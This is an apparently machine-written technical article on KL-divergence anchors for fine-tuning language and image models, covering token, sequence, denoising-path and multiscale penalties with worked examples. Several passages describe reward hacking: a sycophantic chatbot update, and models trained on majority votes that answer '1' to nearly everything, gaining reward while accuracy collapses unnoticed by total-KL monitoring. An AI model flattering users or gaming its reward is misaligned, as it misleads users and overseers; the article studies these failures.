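# Anchoring a fine-tuned model to its base at coarse and fine levels of detail

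## What it means to anchor a model, and at what level of detail

An anchor is a training penalty meant to limit how far an AI model moves from an earlier version of itself. Developers use anchors during fine-tuning, when they take a model that has already learned from a large body of text or images and train it further for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or drawing pictures that people like. The earlier version, called the reference model, stays frozen during fine-tuning. Any change from it, intended or not, is called drift.

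Fine-tuning is meant to produce some drift, so an anchor penalizes change rather than forbidding it. The same change can receive quite different penalties depending on whether the anchor measures single words, finished answers or the network's internal activity, and a change it doesn't measure receives no penalty.

### Why developers add a penalty

Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, a scoring function gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between responses. Its score only approximates what people want, so optimizing hard for it tends to produce responses that score well but lack the qualities the designers meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

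*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, extremely sycophantic. When a user wrote that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged them. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce such replies when it gives more weight to sounding supportive than to being accurate. An anchor penalizes such replies heavily if the reference model seldom gave them.

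Training towards one goal can also erode abilities that the reward does not test, which is known as forgetting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the performance of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fell on public language benchmarks during training.

Another reason to anchor a model is to limit mode collapse, a loss of variety in what it generates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when a model is trained only to maximise expected reward, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring response every time (or to split probability among exact ties). This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that a single best output may be enough for translation or summarisation, though a collapsed model can no longer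 show how uncertain it is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective itself, so an anchor only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) anchors image generators both to limit mode collapse and to preserve what they learned in pretraining.

### KL divergence and its two directions

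The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value, so it is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. It averages over samples from $P$, which is the fine-tuned model in reverse KL and the reference model in forward KL.

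Suppose people ask a model for feedback on an essay, and the reference model replies with a plain assessment 50% of the time, a clarifying question 49% of the time and flattery 1% of the time. The table compares these rates with those of two imaginary fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Plain | Question | Flattery | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
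| Version that never asks questions | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.68 | infinite |
| Version that often flatters | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The flattering version has the highest reverse KL because it puts half its probability on a reply to which the reference gave almost none. That term alone is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96, and the other two terms lower the total slightly. The same version's forward KL is 0.64, nearly all of it from the probability that the other replies lost, because forward KL weights flattery by only 1%. Forward KL is infinite for the version that never asks questions, because that version gives zero probability to a reply the reference often gave.

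Reverse KL penalizes a model that collapses to a single reply. The abandoned replies contribute zero to the sum, but their probability moves to the remaining reply, and the divergence becomes minus the logarithm of that reply's reference probability. For a model that gives only plain assessments, the penalty would be 0.69. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty because it is finite, whereas forward KL would be infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, therefore overstates the contrast between the two when it says that a model can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL "without penalty".

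Cha and Cho (2025) note in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that the reverse KL penalty on a response grows without limit as the response's probability under the reference model approaches zero, whether the response is good or bad. A desirable behaviour that the reference model almost never shows is therefore hard to teach.

### The penalised objective and its solution

Written out, training with a reverse-KL anchor looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

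$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify one unit of divergence. If $\pi$ may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

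The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) derives this in a few lines. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm as $\exp(r/\beta)$ then leaves the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, minus $\ln Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. *FestDPO* (2026) also uses this formula for image generators that work in very few steps.

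If a faulty reward model in the essay example gives flattery a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the optimal share of flattery rises from 1% to 2.7% with $\beta=1$, to 60% with $\beta=0.2$, and to 99.6% with $\beta=0.1$. Plain assessments and questions keep their old ratio of 50 to 49 at every $\beta$, because the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal reward by the same number. In theory, then, the anchor protects variety among responses with equal reward. It offers much less protection against a reward that favors the wrong responses, because a $\beta$ low enough for the model to learn something new from a good reward also lets it learn from a bad one.

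Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. This separates two possible failures: the target $\pi^*$ may describe the wrong behaviour, or training may never reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the second, for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. A network can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but to match $\pi^*$ it must spread probability over every valid answer in the right proportions, which requires coordinated choices at each point where the text could branch. The paper predicts that with a small $\beta$, training in practice will drift towards a single answer instead of reaching $\pi^*$.

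### Where the practice came from

The idea reached generative models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy (a rule for choosing actions). In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on data, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and trained another copy on a reward minus the KL divergence from the frozen one. They tried this on melodies, with rules of music theory as the reward, and on text strings that encode drug-like molecules. They distrusted the reward because nobody could fully specify what makes a melody beautiful, so the network still had to learn most of that from data.

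Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early large language model, with a reward learned from human comparisons. They used the penalty to keep outputs varied and to hold the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores were still valid. In tasks where people judged only style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug that reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact led the model to write fluent text of the most objectionable kind, which suggested the limits of the penalty.

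Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to train InstructGPT in 2022, applying it at every token relative to a version of the model already trained on human demonstrations. They also mixed pretraining text into the training to counter forgetting. Many other ways of restraining training have since been tried and dropped, and Lambert, in the November 2026 edition of the book, still describes KL divergence from a reference model, measured on generated samples, as the most popular.

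### How text and images take shape

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text, and draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a response is a sum with one term per token. The per-token penalties in InstructGPT therefore add up to the whole-response penalty that Ziegler and colleagues defined, although training can credit the parts to different tokens. Weighting the terms breaks this equality. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), for instance, multiplies each token's term by an estimate of how certain the reference model was, which reduces the penalty for departing from that model where it was unsure.

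Image generators work differently. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. A flow model does something close to this with a learned velocity, a direction of travel from noise to picture. *DexOPD* (2026) gives the usual recipe. Mix a clean image $x_{\text{clean}}$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $\sigma$,

$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,x_{\text{clean}}+\sigma\,\epsilon,$$

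and train the network to predict the direction $\epsilon-x_{\text{clean}}$ from the mixture, the noise level and the prompt. To generate, start at $\sigma=1$, which is pure noise, and follow the predicted direction backwards in small steps to $\sigma=0$.

Diffusion models form an image's large structure before its details. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) describes a rough outline that is visible from the earliest steps and detail that fills in later, and *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same order in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The position of a denoising step is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the features it determines.

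The probability of a text response is easy to compute, but the probability of a finished image is a sum over every route from noise to that image and has no usable formula. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) argues that it makes sense to penalise only the finished image. Because that penalty can't be computed, the method penalises each denoising step instead, relying on a proof that the sum of the step penalties is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images.

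In either kind of network, each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. The list at a given layer and token (or image patch) is a hidden state. Two models can produce the same output from different hidden states, so a penalty on hidden states can be above zero even when a penalty on outputs is zero.

### What an anchor compares, and on which inputs

Designing an anchor requires deciding what to compare between the fine-tuned model and its base. The options range from the choice of a single token to the consequences of the model's behaviour.

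| Penalty | Compares | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level penalty | Next-token choice | Computes, weights or credits a charge separately at each token |
| Sequence-level penalty | Whole response | Charges for the change in the probability of the complete response |
| Velocity anchor | Denoising step | Charges for the squared difference between the two models' denoising directions |
| Path divergence | Denoising trajectory | Takes the KL divergence between whole trajectories, intermediate states included |
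| Endpoint penalty | Finished image | Takes the KL divergence between distributions of finished images, whatever route produced them |
| Feature-distance penalty | Hidden state | Charges for the squared distance between the two models' hidden states |
| Trait penalty | Trait coordinate | Charges for movement in one number that tracks a single tendency, such as flattery |
| Occupancy penalty | Outcome | Compares the situations and actions that the two models actually bring about |
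| Hierarchical relative entropy | Several levels of detail | Adds weighted KL divergences taken after successive coarse-grainings, which are maps that discard detail, such as shrinking an image |

The designer also has to choose which inputs to compare the models on, a choice that gets less attention. Fan and colleagues describe two options for images. Their reinforcement-learning method measures divergence on fresh images from the model in training, so the penalty also covers any new kinds of images it starts to produce. Their supervised method takes images that the reference model generated beforehand, adds noise, and penalises the squared difference between the two models' denoising directions on those noisy images. This comparison misses images that only the fine-tuned model would produce. A penalty can also skip parts of an output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains models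 to reason without an answer key, sums its penalty over the reasoning tokens and excludes the final answer.

A penalty directly restrains a language model only on the prompts used to compute it. If those are all coding prompts, the penalty can affect answers about medicine or marriage only indirectly, through the weights that all the model's answers share. This matters in practice because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to harmful behaviour in many other areas. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

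## How a divergence divides between coarse and fine changes

A model can change coarsely, for example by answering on a different topic, or finely, by wording the same answer differently. The KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its reference model is exactly the sum of a coarse part and a fine part. This sum lets us work out what an anchor leaves unconstrained when it compares only a summary of each output, and how penalties on tokens, whole responses, denoising steps and finished images are related.

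### The chain rule

Let $x$ be a complete output and $c=T(x)$ a coarse description of it, where the coarse-graining $T$ might shrink an image to a thumbnail or keep only the topic of an answer. Write $P$ for the fine-tuned model's distribution and $Q$ for the reference model's. Because $x$ determines $c$, the probability of an output is the probability of its coarse description times the probability of the output given that description. This holds for both models, so

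$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}+\ln\frac{P(x|c)}{Q(x|c)}.$$

Averaging both sides over outputs from the fine-tuned model gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X\|Q_X)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C\|Q_C)+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(x|c)\,\|\,Q(x|c))\big].$$

The total divergence is the divergence between the coarse descriptions plus the average divergence in detail once the coarse description is fixed. Asadi (2025) proves in *Hierarchical Maximum Entropy via the Renormalization Group* that this holds for any map from fine to coarse descriptions. Neither part can be negative, so the coarse divergence never exceeds the total. This result, called the data-processing inequality, means that discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

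The two fine-tuned versions in the essay-feedback example show how much the choice of coarse description matters. The reference model gave plain assessments 50% of the time, questions 49% and flattery 1%.

| Version | Coarse description | Coarse part | Detail part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | Flattery or not | 0 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Never asks questions | Question or not | 0.673 | 0.003 | 0.676 |
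| Often flatters | Flattery or not | 1.614 | 0.000 | 1.614 |
| Often flatters | Question or not | 0.121 | 1.493 | 1.614 |

An anchor on the rate of flattery alone would not penalize the first version, although that version has dropped a reply the reference gave half the time. An anchor on the rate of questions alone would penalize almost all of that change, but its penalty for a model that flatters in half its replies would be only 0.121.

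Reward training exploits whatever is free. Under a coarse-only penalty with coefficient $\beta$, nothing opposes the reward within a class of outputs that share a description, so the optimum puts all of the class's probability on its highest-scoring member. The probability of the class itself becomes

$$P^*(c)\;\propto\;Q(c)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\max_{x:\,T(x)=c} r(x)\Big).$$

This formula does not include the reference probability of the highest-scoring output. A model anchored only on topic could therefore answer every question about tax in the one phrasing that the reward model scores highest, even if the reference model would almost never write it. The full KL penalty also applies to that phrasing, with the same weight per unit of divergence as for a change of topic.

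Even the full penalty can be small for some changes, because it weights the divergence within each class by how often the fine-tuned model produces that class. Suppose one kind of reply makes up 1% of outputs before and after training, and training shifts all the probability within it to a version that made up 1% of those replies under the reference model. The divergence within that class is ln 100, or 4.61, but it adds only 0.046 to the total. A full anchor therefore does little to preserve the details of behaviour that is rare on the training prompts.

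### Tokens and whole responses

For text, the coarse description can be the opening of a response and the detail the token that follows. Asadi uses the physicists' term "decimation" for coarse-graining of this kind, which removes one block of variables at a time and leaves the rest intact. Applying the chain rule once per token gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big),$$

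where $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The formula averages the earlier token-by-token sum over responses that the fine-tuned model itself writes.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model opens its feedback with "The" 99% of the time and "Wow" 1% of the time, and follows "Wow" with "genius" in 1% of cases. A fine-tuned version opens with "Wow" half the time and always follows it with "genius", but continues as before after "The". The first word contributes 1.61 to the divergence. The second contributes 4.61 whenever the first is "Wow", which adds 2.30 on average, for a total of 3.92. Comparing whole responses gives the same total. "Wow genius" has probability 0.5 under the fine-tuned model and 0.0001 under the reference model, and contributes 4.26. Responses that begin with "The" are about half as likely as before and contribute −0.34.

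A token-level penalty and a sequence-level penalty are thus the same quantity unless the calculation weights tokens unequally or divides by the length of the response. Dividing by length means a model can lower its penalty by writing more. The example totals 3.92, an average of 1.96 per token. If the model pads each response with 18 more tokens on which it agrees with its reference, the total stays at 3.92 but the average falls to 0.20.

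The total also depends on which model wrote the text. If a developer computes the token divergences on responses from the reference model, "Wow" appears in only 1% of them, and the total drops from 3.92 to 1.66. Nearly all of the contribution from "genius" disappears, because these responses rarely reach the point where the two models give it different probabilities.

The gradient can differ even when the value is the same. The total changes with the next-token probabilities after each opening and with how often the model writes that opening. Training code that treats the sampled openings as fixed computes only the first effect. It pushes the model away from "genius" after "Wow", but the 4.61 that follows "Wow" does not make "Wow" itself less likely. A penalty on the probability of the complete response includes both effects.

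### Denoising routes and finished images

The same argument applies to image generators, with denoising steps in place of tokens. At each step a typical diffusion sampler computes a slightly cleaner image and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise. Given the same noisy image, two models therefore produce two Gaussian distributions with the same spread $s$ and different centres $\mu$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence between them is

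$$\frac{\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) do this for DDPM, a standard diffusion sampler, in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*. They write each centre in terms of the model's score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its log-probability fastest. The divergence at a step is then the squared difference between the two scores, multiplied by a weight that depends only on the noise schedule. With DDPM's usual choice of $s$, the weight is half the variance of the noise that the corresponding noising step adds.

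Scores and velocities carry the same information. For the mixture of image and noise described earlier, with noise proportion $\sigma$, the difference between two models' scores is their velocity difference multiplied by $-(1-\sigma)/\sigma$. The divergence at each step is therefore also a squared velocity difference with a known weight $w_t$. Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, so the starting point adds nothing, and the chain rule gives the path divergence as

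$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{path}}\|Q_{\text{path}})=\mathbb{E}\sum_t w_t\,\|v(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

The average is over noisy images that the fine-tuned model passes through as it generates. A velocity anchor with exactly these weights is the path divergence, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also states.

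To compare it with a penalty on finished images, take the finished image as the coarse description of a path and the route to it as the detail:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{path}}\|Q_{\text{path}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{image}}\|Q_{\text{image}})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\text{route}|\text{image})\,\|\,Q(\text{route}|\text{image}))\big].$$

The inequality behind Fan and colleagues' step-by-step penalty follows because the last term cannot be negative. That term is the gap between the two penalties, and it measures how much the fine-tuned model and its base differ in the routes they take to the same images.

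The path divergence can be much larger than the divergence between finished images. Suppose a generator passes through one intermediate state, which is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2. From state 1, the reference model draws a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, and from state 2 it does the reverse. A fine-tuned version swaps the two rules. Both models draw cats and dogs equally often, so the divergence between their finished images is zero, but the path divergence is 1.76. Real generators can also produce the same images by different paths. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) point out in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that many different velocity fields produce the same distribution of images at every moment of the process. If the images form a round cloud, for instance, rotating it about its centre moves the points but leaves the distribution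 unchanged.

*Score as Action* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the divergence between finished images as equal to the integral of weighted squared score differences. Its proof shows only that the divergence is less than or equal to this integral, and the cat-and-dog example shows that the two are not always equal.

The gap should close at the optimum. When the reward depends only on the finished image, changing the route to an image adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the ideal fine-tuned process changes the mix of images and keeps the reference model's routes to each one. Passaro and colleagues derive this from the equation above. However, the route includes the starting noise, which the sampler always draws from the same distribution. If the starting noise partly determines the image, a model cannot change the mix of images and also keep every route. Passaro and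 colleagues mention Adjoint Matching, a fine-tuning method whose "memoryless" noise schedule makes the optimum for routes agree with the optimum for finished images.

In practice, many velocity anchors are not path divergences, because developers often leave out the weights or evaluate the anchor on finished images with fresh noise added, instead of on the states the sampler went through. Passaro and colleagues say these shortcuts weaken the anchor's link to the divergence between finished images. They keep the velocity anchor, which stabilises training, and add a second penalty on the finished images.

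This link does not hold for samplers that add no noise at each step. If two such models differ at all, they send the same noisy image to two different points, and the KL divergence between two separate points is infinite, however close together they are. The squared velocity difference remains finite, so it no longer measures the path divergence. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) gives a related result for ordinary training. With a noise-free sampler, the divergence between the data and the generated images contains an extra term, which training the network to match the data's scores does not control. A small velocity anchor therefore gives no general bound on the KL divergence between the two models' finished images when the generator runs without noise.

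### Noise levels as scales

Tokens come in order of position, but denoising steps come roughly in order of scale, so a penalty that varies from step to step can favour coarse or fine features. The mathematical basis is an identity for the divergence between any two sufficiently smooth distributions of images, $p$ and $q$. Add noise gradually to both until almost nothing but noise remains, and write $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the distributions at time $t$. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, prove that

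$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)=\frac12\int_0^T g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big\|\nabla\ln p_t-\nabla\ln q_t\big\|^2\,dt+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|q_T),$$

where $g(t)$ sets how fast the process adds noise and $\nabla\ln p_t$ is the score of the noisy images. The last term is close to zero, because by time $T$ both distributions are nearly pure noise.

Noise makes the two sets of images harder to tell apart, so the divergence between them falls from its full value to almost zero. At each moment, it falls at a rate of half $g(t)^2$ times the average squared difference between the scores. The identity integrates this rate over time to recover the original divergence. *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) gives the rate for Gaussian noise added at a constant speed, and *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) uses the same integral to derive the training objective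 of diffusion models.

Noise levels correspond to scales of detail. Suppose an image has two independent Gaussian features: overall brightness, with variance 100, and a fine texture, with variance 1. If fine-tuning shifts the mean of each by one standard deviation, each shift contributes 0.5 to the KL divergence. Adding noise with variance 10 hides most of the texture shift, reducing its contribution to 0.045, but reduces the brightness shift's contribution only to 0.455. Noise levels below that variance therefore account for 91% of the texture shift's contribution and 9% of the brightness shift's, and higher noise levels account for the rest. An anchor that counted only the lower noise levels would penalize the texture shift ten times as much as the equally large brightness shift.

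Photographs are similar because their large-scale features vary much more than their fine ones, so noise hides the fine features first. The separation is gradual, as the 9% shows, and depends on a feature's size rather than its importance. For example, changing one letter on a road sign is a fine change even if it alters the sign's meaning.

The identity is exact only when each network outputs the true score of its own noisy images. Reversing the noising process then reproduces the same routes for both models, so routes contribute nothing to the path divergence. For an imperfect network, Song and colleagues prove only that the divergence is at most the weighted sum of squared score errors plus the small term at time $T$.

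Song and colleagues also tested the exact weights from the identity in ordinary training. Earlier work had usually given very little weight to the lowest noise levels. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, switching to the exact weights improved the model's image predictions from 3.13 to 3.06 bits per dimension. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones in the features of an image-recognition network, worsened from 3.09 to 7.88, though Song and colleagues saw no obvious difference in visual quality. The experiment involved training from data rather than fine-tuning, but it suggests that the KL divergence gives more weight to fine detail than some common measures of image quality do. A designer who cares about those measures has a reason to choose other weights.

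### Hierarchical relative entropy

Asadi's 2025 paper treats the choice of weights across scales as a problem in its own right. Start with the full output $X^{(1)}$ and apply coarse-grainings one after another to get $X^{(2)},\dots,X^{(d)}$. The hierarchical relative entropy is then

$$D_w(P\|Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{X^{(i)}}\,\|\,Q_{X^{(i)}}\big).$$

The levels overlap. The divergence between full images already contains the divergence between thumbnails, so a change to the thumbnail incurs a charge at both levels. Asadi uses the chain rule to separate them. With $W_i=w_1+\dots+w_i$, the sum of the weights up to level $i$,

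$$D_w(P\|Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}W_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{X^{(i)}|X^{(i+1)}}\,\|\,Q_{X^{(i)}|X^{(i+1)}}\big)\Big]+W_d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{X^{(d)}}\,\|\,Q_{X^{(d)}}\big).$$

The detail that each coarse-graining discards now appears only once, multiplied by its effective weight $W_i$. Since the individual weights are positive, $W_i$ grows with each coarser level, so no choice of positive weights can penalize fine changes more than coarse ones. If the coarse descriptions of a text are its successively shorter openings, changes to early tokens always carry at least as much weight as changes to later ones.

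Multiplying the natural weights on noise levels by a factor that rises with the noise gives a continuous version of hierarchical relative entropy, in which increasingly noisy images serve as the coarser descriptions. A factor that falls with the noise penalizes fine changes more heavily, and writing the result as a sum of divergences between whole distributions would require negative weights. It is still a legitimate penalty, but it lies outside Asadi's family.

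With a reward $r$, the goal is to maximise expected reward minus $D_w(P\|Q)$. Asadi proves that the solution is unique and gives a procedure for finding it, which resembles the renormalization group, a method physicists use to study a system at successively larger scales:

1. Tilt the reference model by the reward: multiply each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/w_1)$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
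2. Coarse-grain the result by adding together the probabilities of all outputs that share a description at the next level.
3. Mix it geometrically with the reference model: raise the coarse probability to the power $W_1/W_2$, multiply by the reference's coarse probability to the power $1-W_1/W_2$, and rescale.
4. Repeat the last two steps at each coarser level, with $W_2/W_3$ and so on as the power. Then rebuild the full distribution from the top, starting with the coarsest description and adding detail at each level in the proportions found there.

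Two levels are enough to show the effect. Suppose outputs fall into two classes, A and B, each with two possible details, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The reward is 1 for detail 1 of class A and 0 for everything else.

With a fine weight of 0.5 and no coarse weight, step 1 multiplies the rewarded output's probability by $e^2$, or 7.39. Class A then has a relative weight of 8.39 and class B has 2, so the probability of A is 0.81. Detail 1 makes up 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, of class A. If the coarse weight is 1.5 instead, the power in step 3 is 0.5/2, or 0.25. The odds of A against B then fall from 4.19 to $4.19^{0.25}$, or 1.43, and the probability of A falls to 0.59. Detail 1's share of class A stays at 0.88 because step 3 rescales each class as a whole.

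The table adds two simpler penalties for comparison. Only one output earns a reward, so the last column is also the expected reward.

| Fine weight | Coarse weight | Probability of A | Share of detail 1 within A | Probability of the rewarded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
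| 0 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 2 keeps the classes about as steady as the two-level penalty does, but it suppresses most of the learning within class A. The coarse-only penalty in the last row also keeps the classes fairly steady, but lets detail 2 disappear from class A.

Whether the two-level penalty is the better choice depends on whether the unwanted behaviour is a coarse or a fine change. If A and B are topics and detail 1 is a clearer way of writing, the model learns to write clearly without steering every conversation towards topic A. If detail 1 is flattery that a faulty reward model rewards, the extra coarse weight doesn't change the share of flattery within A, and it reduces flattery overall only by making topic A less common.

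Asadi and Abbe (2020), in *Maximum Multiscale Entropy and Neural Network Regularization*, had already defined the same sum as "multiscale relative entropy" and found its minimiser for arbitrary coarse-grainings. They applied it to the weights of a neural network, with the layers as levels. In a simulation where a network learned from data generated by a shallower one, the multiscale method had a lower error than its single-scale counterpart. The 2025 paper contains mathematics and worked cases but no fine-tuning experiment so, judging by these two papers, the method's value as an anchor for a large generative model is still a conjecture.

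Applying the procedure to such a model would also require approximations, because it assumes that one can list the outputs and add up their probabilities. That is impossible for all the responses on a given topic or all the images that shrink to a given thumbnail. If there are only a few classes, a developer could instead sample from both models, sort the samples with a classifier and compare how often each class appears.

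Training can apply the coarse penalty as a correction to the reward. Passaro and colleagues show that a convex penalty on the distribution of finished outputs acts like an extra reward for each sample, and this applies to the coarse KL divergence because it is convex. Each output in class $c$ would receive an extra reward of $-w_2\ln(P(c)/Q(c))$. At the example's solution with both weights, this lowers the reward for every output in class A by 0.24 and raises it for every output in class B by 0.29.

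The estimate is least reliable for rare classes. If the reference model shows some behaviour once in 10,000 responses, a developer needs about 100,000 samples from it to see ten cases.

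## What a small divergence still allows: theorems and simulated tasks

Suppose a model has to end its response with "yes" or "no", and the reference model chooses "no" 1% of the time. Fine-tuning reverses this, so the new version chooses "no" 99% of the time. The KL divergence for that one token is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}=4.50$$

nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves the answer alone but shifts the style of a 500-token response by 0.01 nats per token. Readers would hardly notice a shift of that size. Where the reference model uses two synonyms equally often, it would mean using one of them 57% of the time. Yet the change of style costs 5 nats in total, slightly more than reversing the answer.

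A penalty on the divergence summed over tokens can therefore be the same for a reversed answer as for a slight change of style. Averaging over tokens doesn't help, because a reversed answer at the end of a 500-token response adds only 0.009 nats per token. The reward determines whether a model changes its style or gives wrong answers within the divergence allowed.

### Collapse in the answer tokens

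*Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that some rewards push a model towards changing only its answer. There is no answer key, so the model writes eight responses to each mathematics problem and earns a reward for those whose final answer matches the most common one. A KL penalty applies at every token. According to the paper's lemma, training then favours concentrating the drift on the answer. Because the reward depends only on the answer and the penalty adds up over every token that changes, changing a long chain of reasoning should incur a larger penalty than changing the few tokens at the end.

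This argument is based on the number of changed tokens, but the divergence also depends on how unlikely each change was under the reference model. Suppose the vote rewards the answer "1". In 10% of the reference model's attempts, the reasoning leads to "1" and the answer follows. In the other 90%, the reasoning leads elsewhere, and the model writes "1" in only one of every 1,000 such attempts. A fine-tuned model could leave the reasoning alone and always write "1", which gives a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1,000, or 6.2 nats. It could also always reason its way to "1", which changes far more tokens but gives a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. This is possible because, after a different first step, the model can continue as the reference model would from there, and those later tokens add nothing to the divergence.

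The exact optimum of the penalised objective confirms this. It preserves the proportions among equally rewarded responses, so it keeps the reasoning the reference model would have used to reach each answer. Most rewarded answers would lack support from their reasoning only if the reference model hardly ever reasoned its way to the rewarded answer. If it did so once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in ten, about nine in ten of the optimal model's "1" answers would contradict the reasoning before them.

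The lemma is a better guide to how training proceeds. An answer that wins the vote becomes more likely, and because the network uses the same weights for every problem, the answer also becomes more likely on other problems, where it wins more votes. The penalty in these runs was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. Under the paper's formula, the pull on a token that has become more likely never exceeds that coefficient, however large the increase. When seven of the eight responses agree, the reward pushes up the tokens in each of those seven with a weight of 0.38, about 75 times the coefficient.

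The experiments trained several open models on 7,500 competition problems. Under majority voting, the divergence on answer tokens rose sharply while the divergence on reasoning tokens grew much more slowly. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was "1". In one response, a model trained this way correctly found the two numbers it had to add and got the right sum, −5/3, but then gave "1" as its final answer. In longer runs, accuracy fell almost to zero while the total KL divergence remained low, so a developer who watched only that total would have had little warning.

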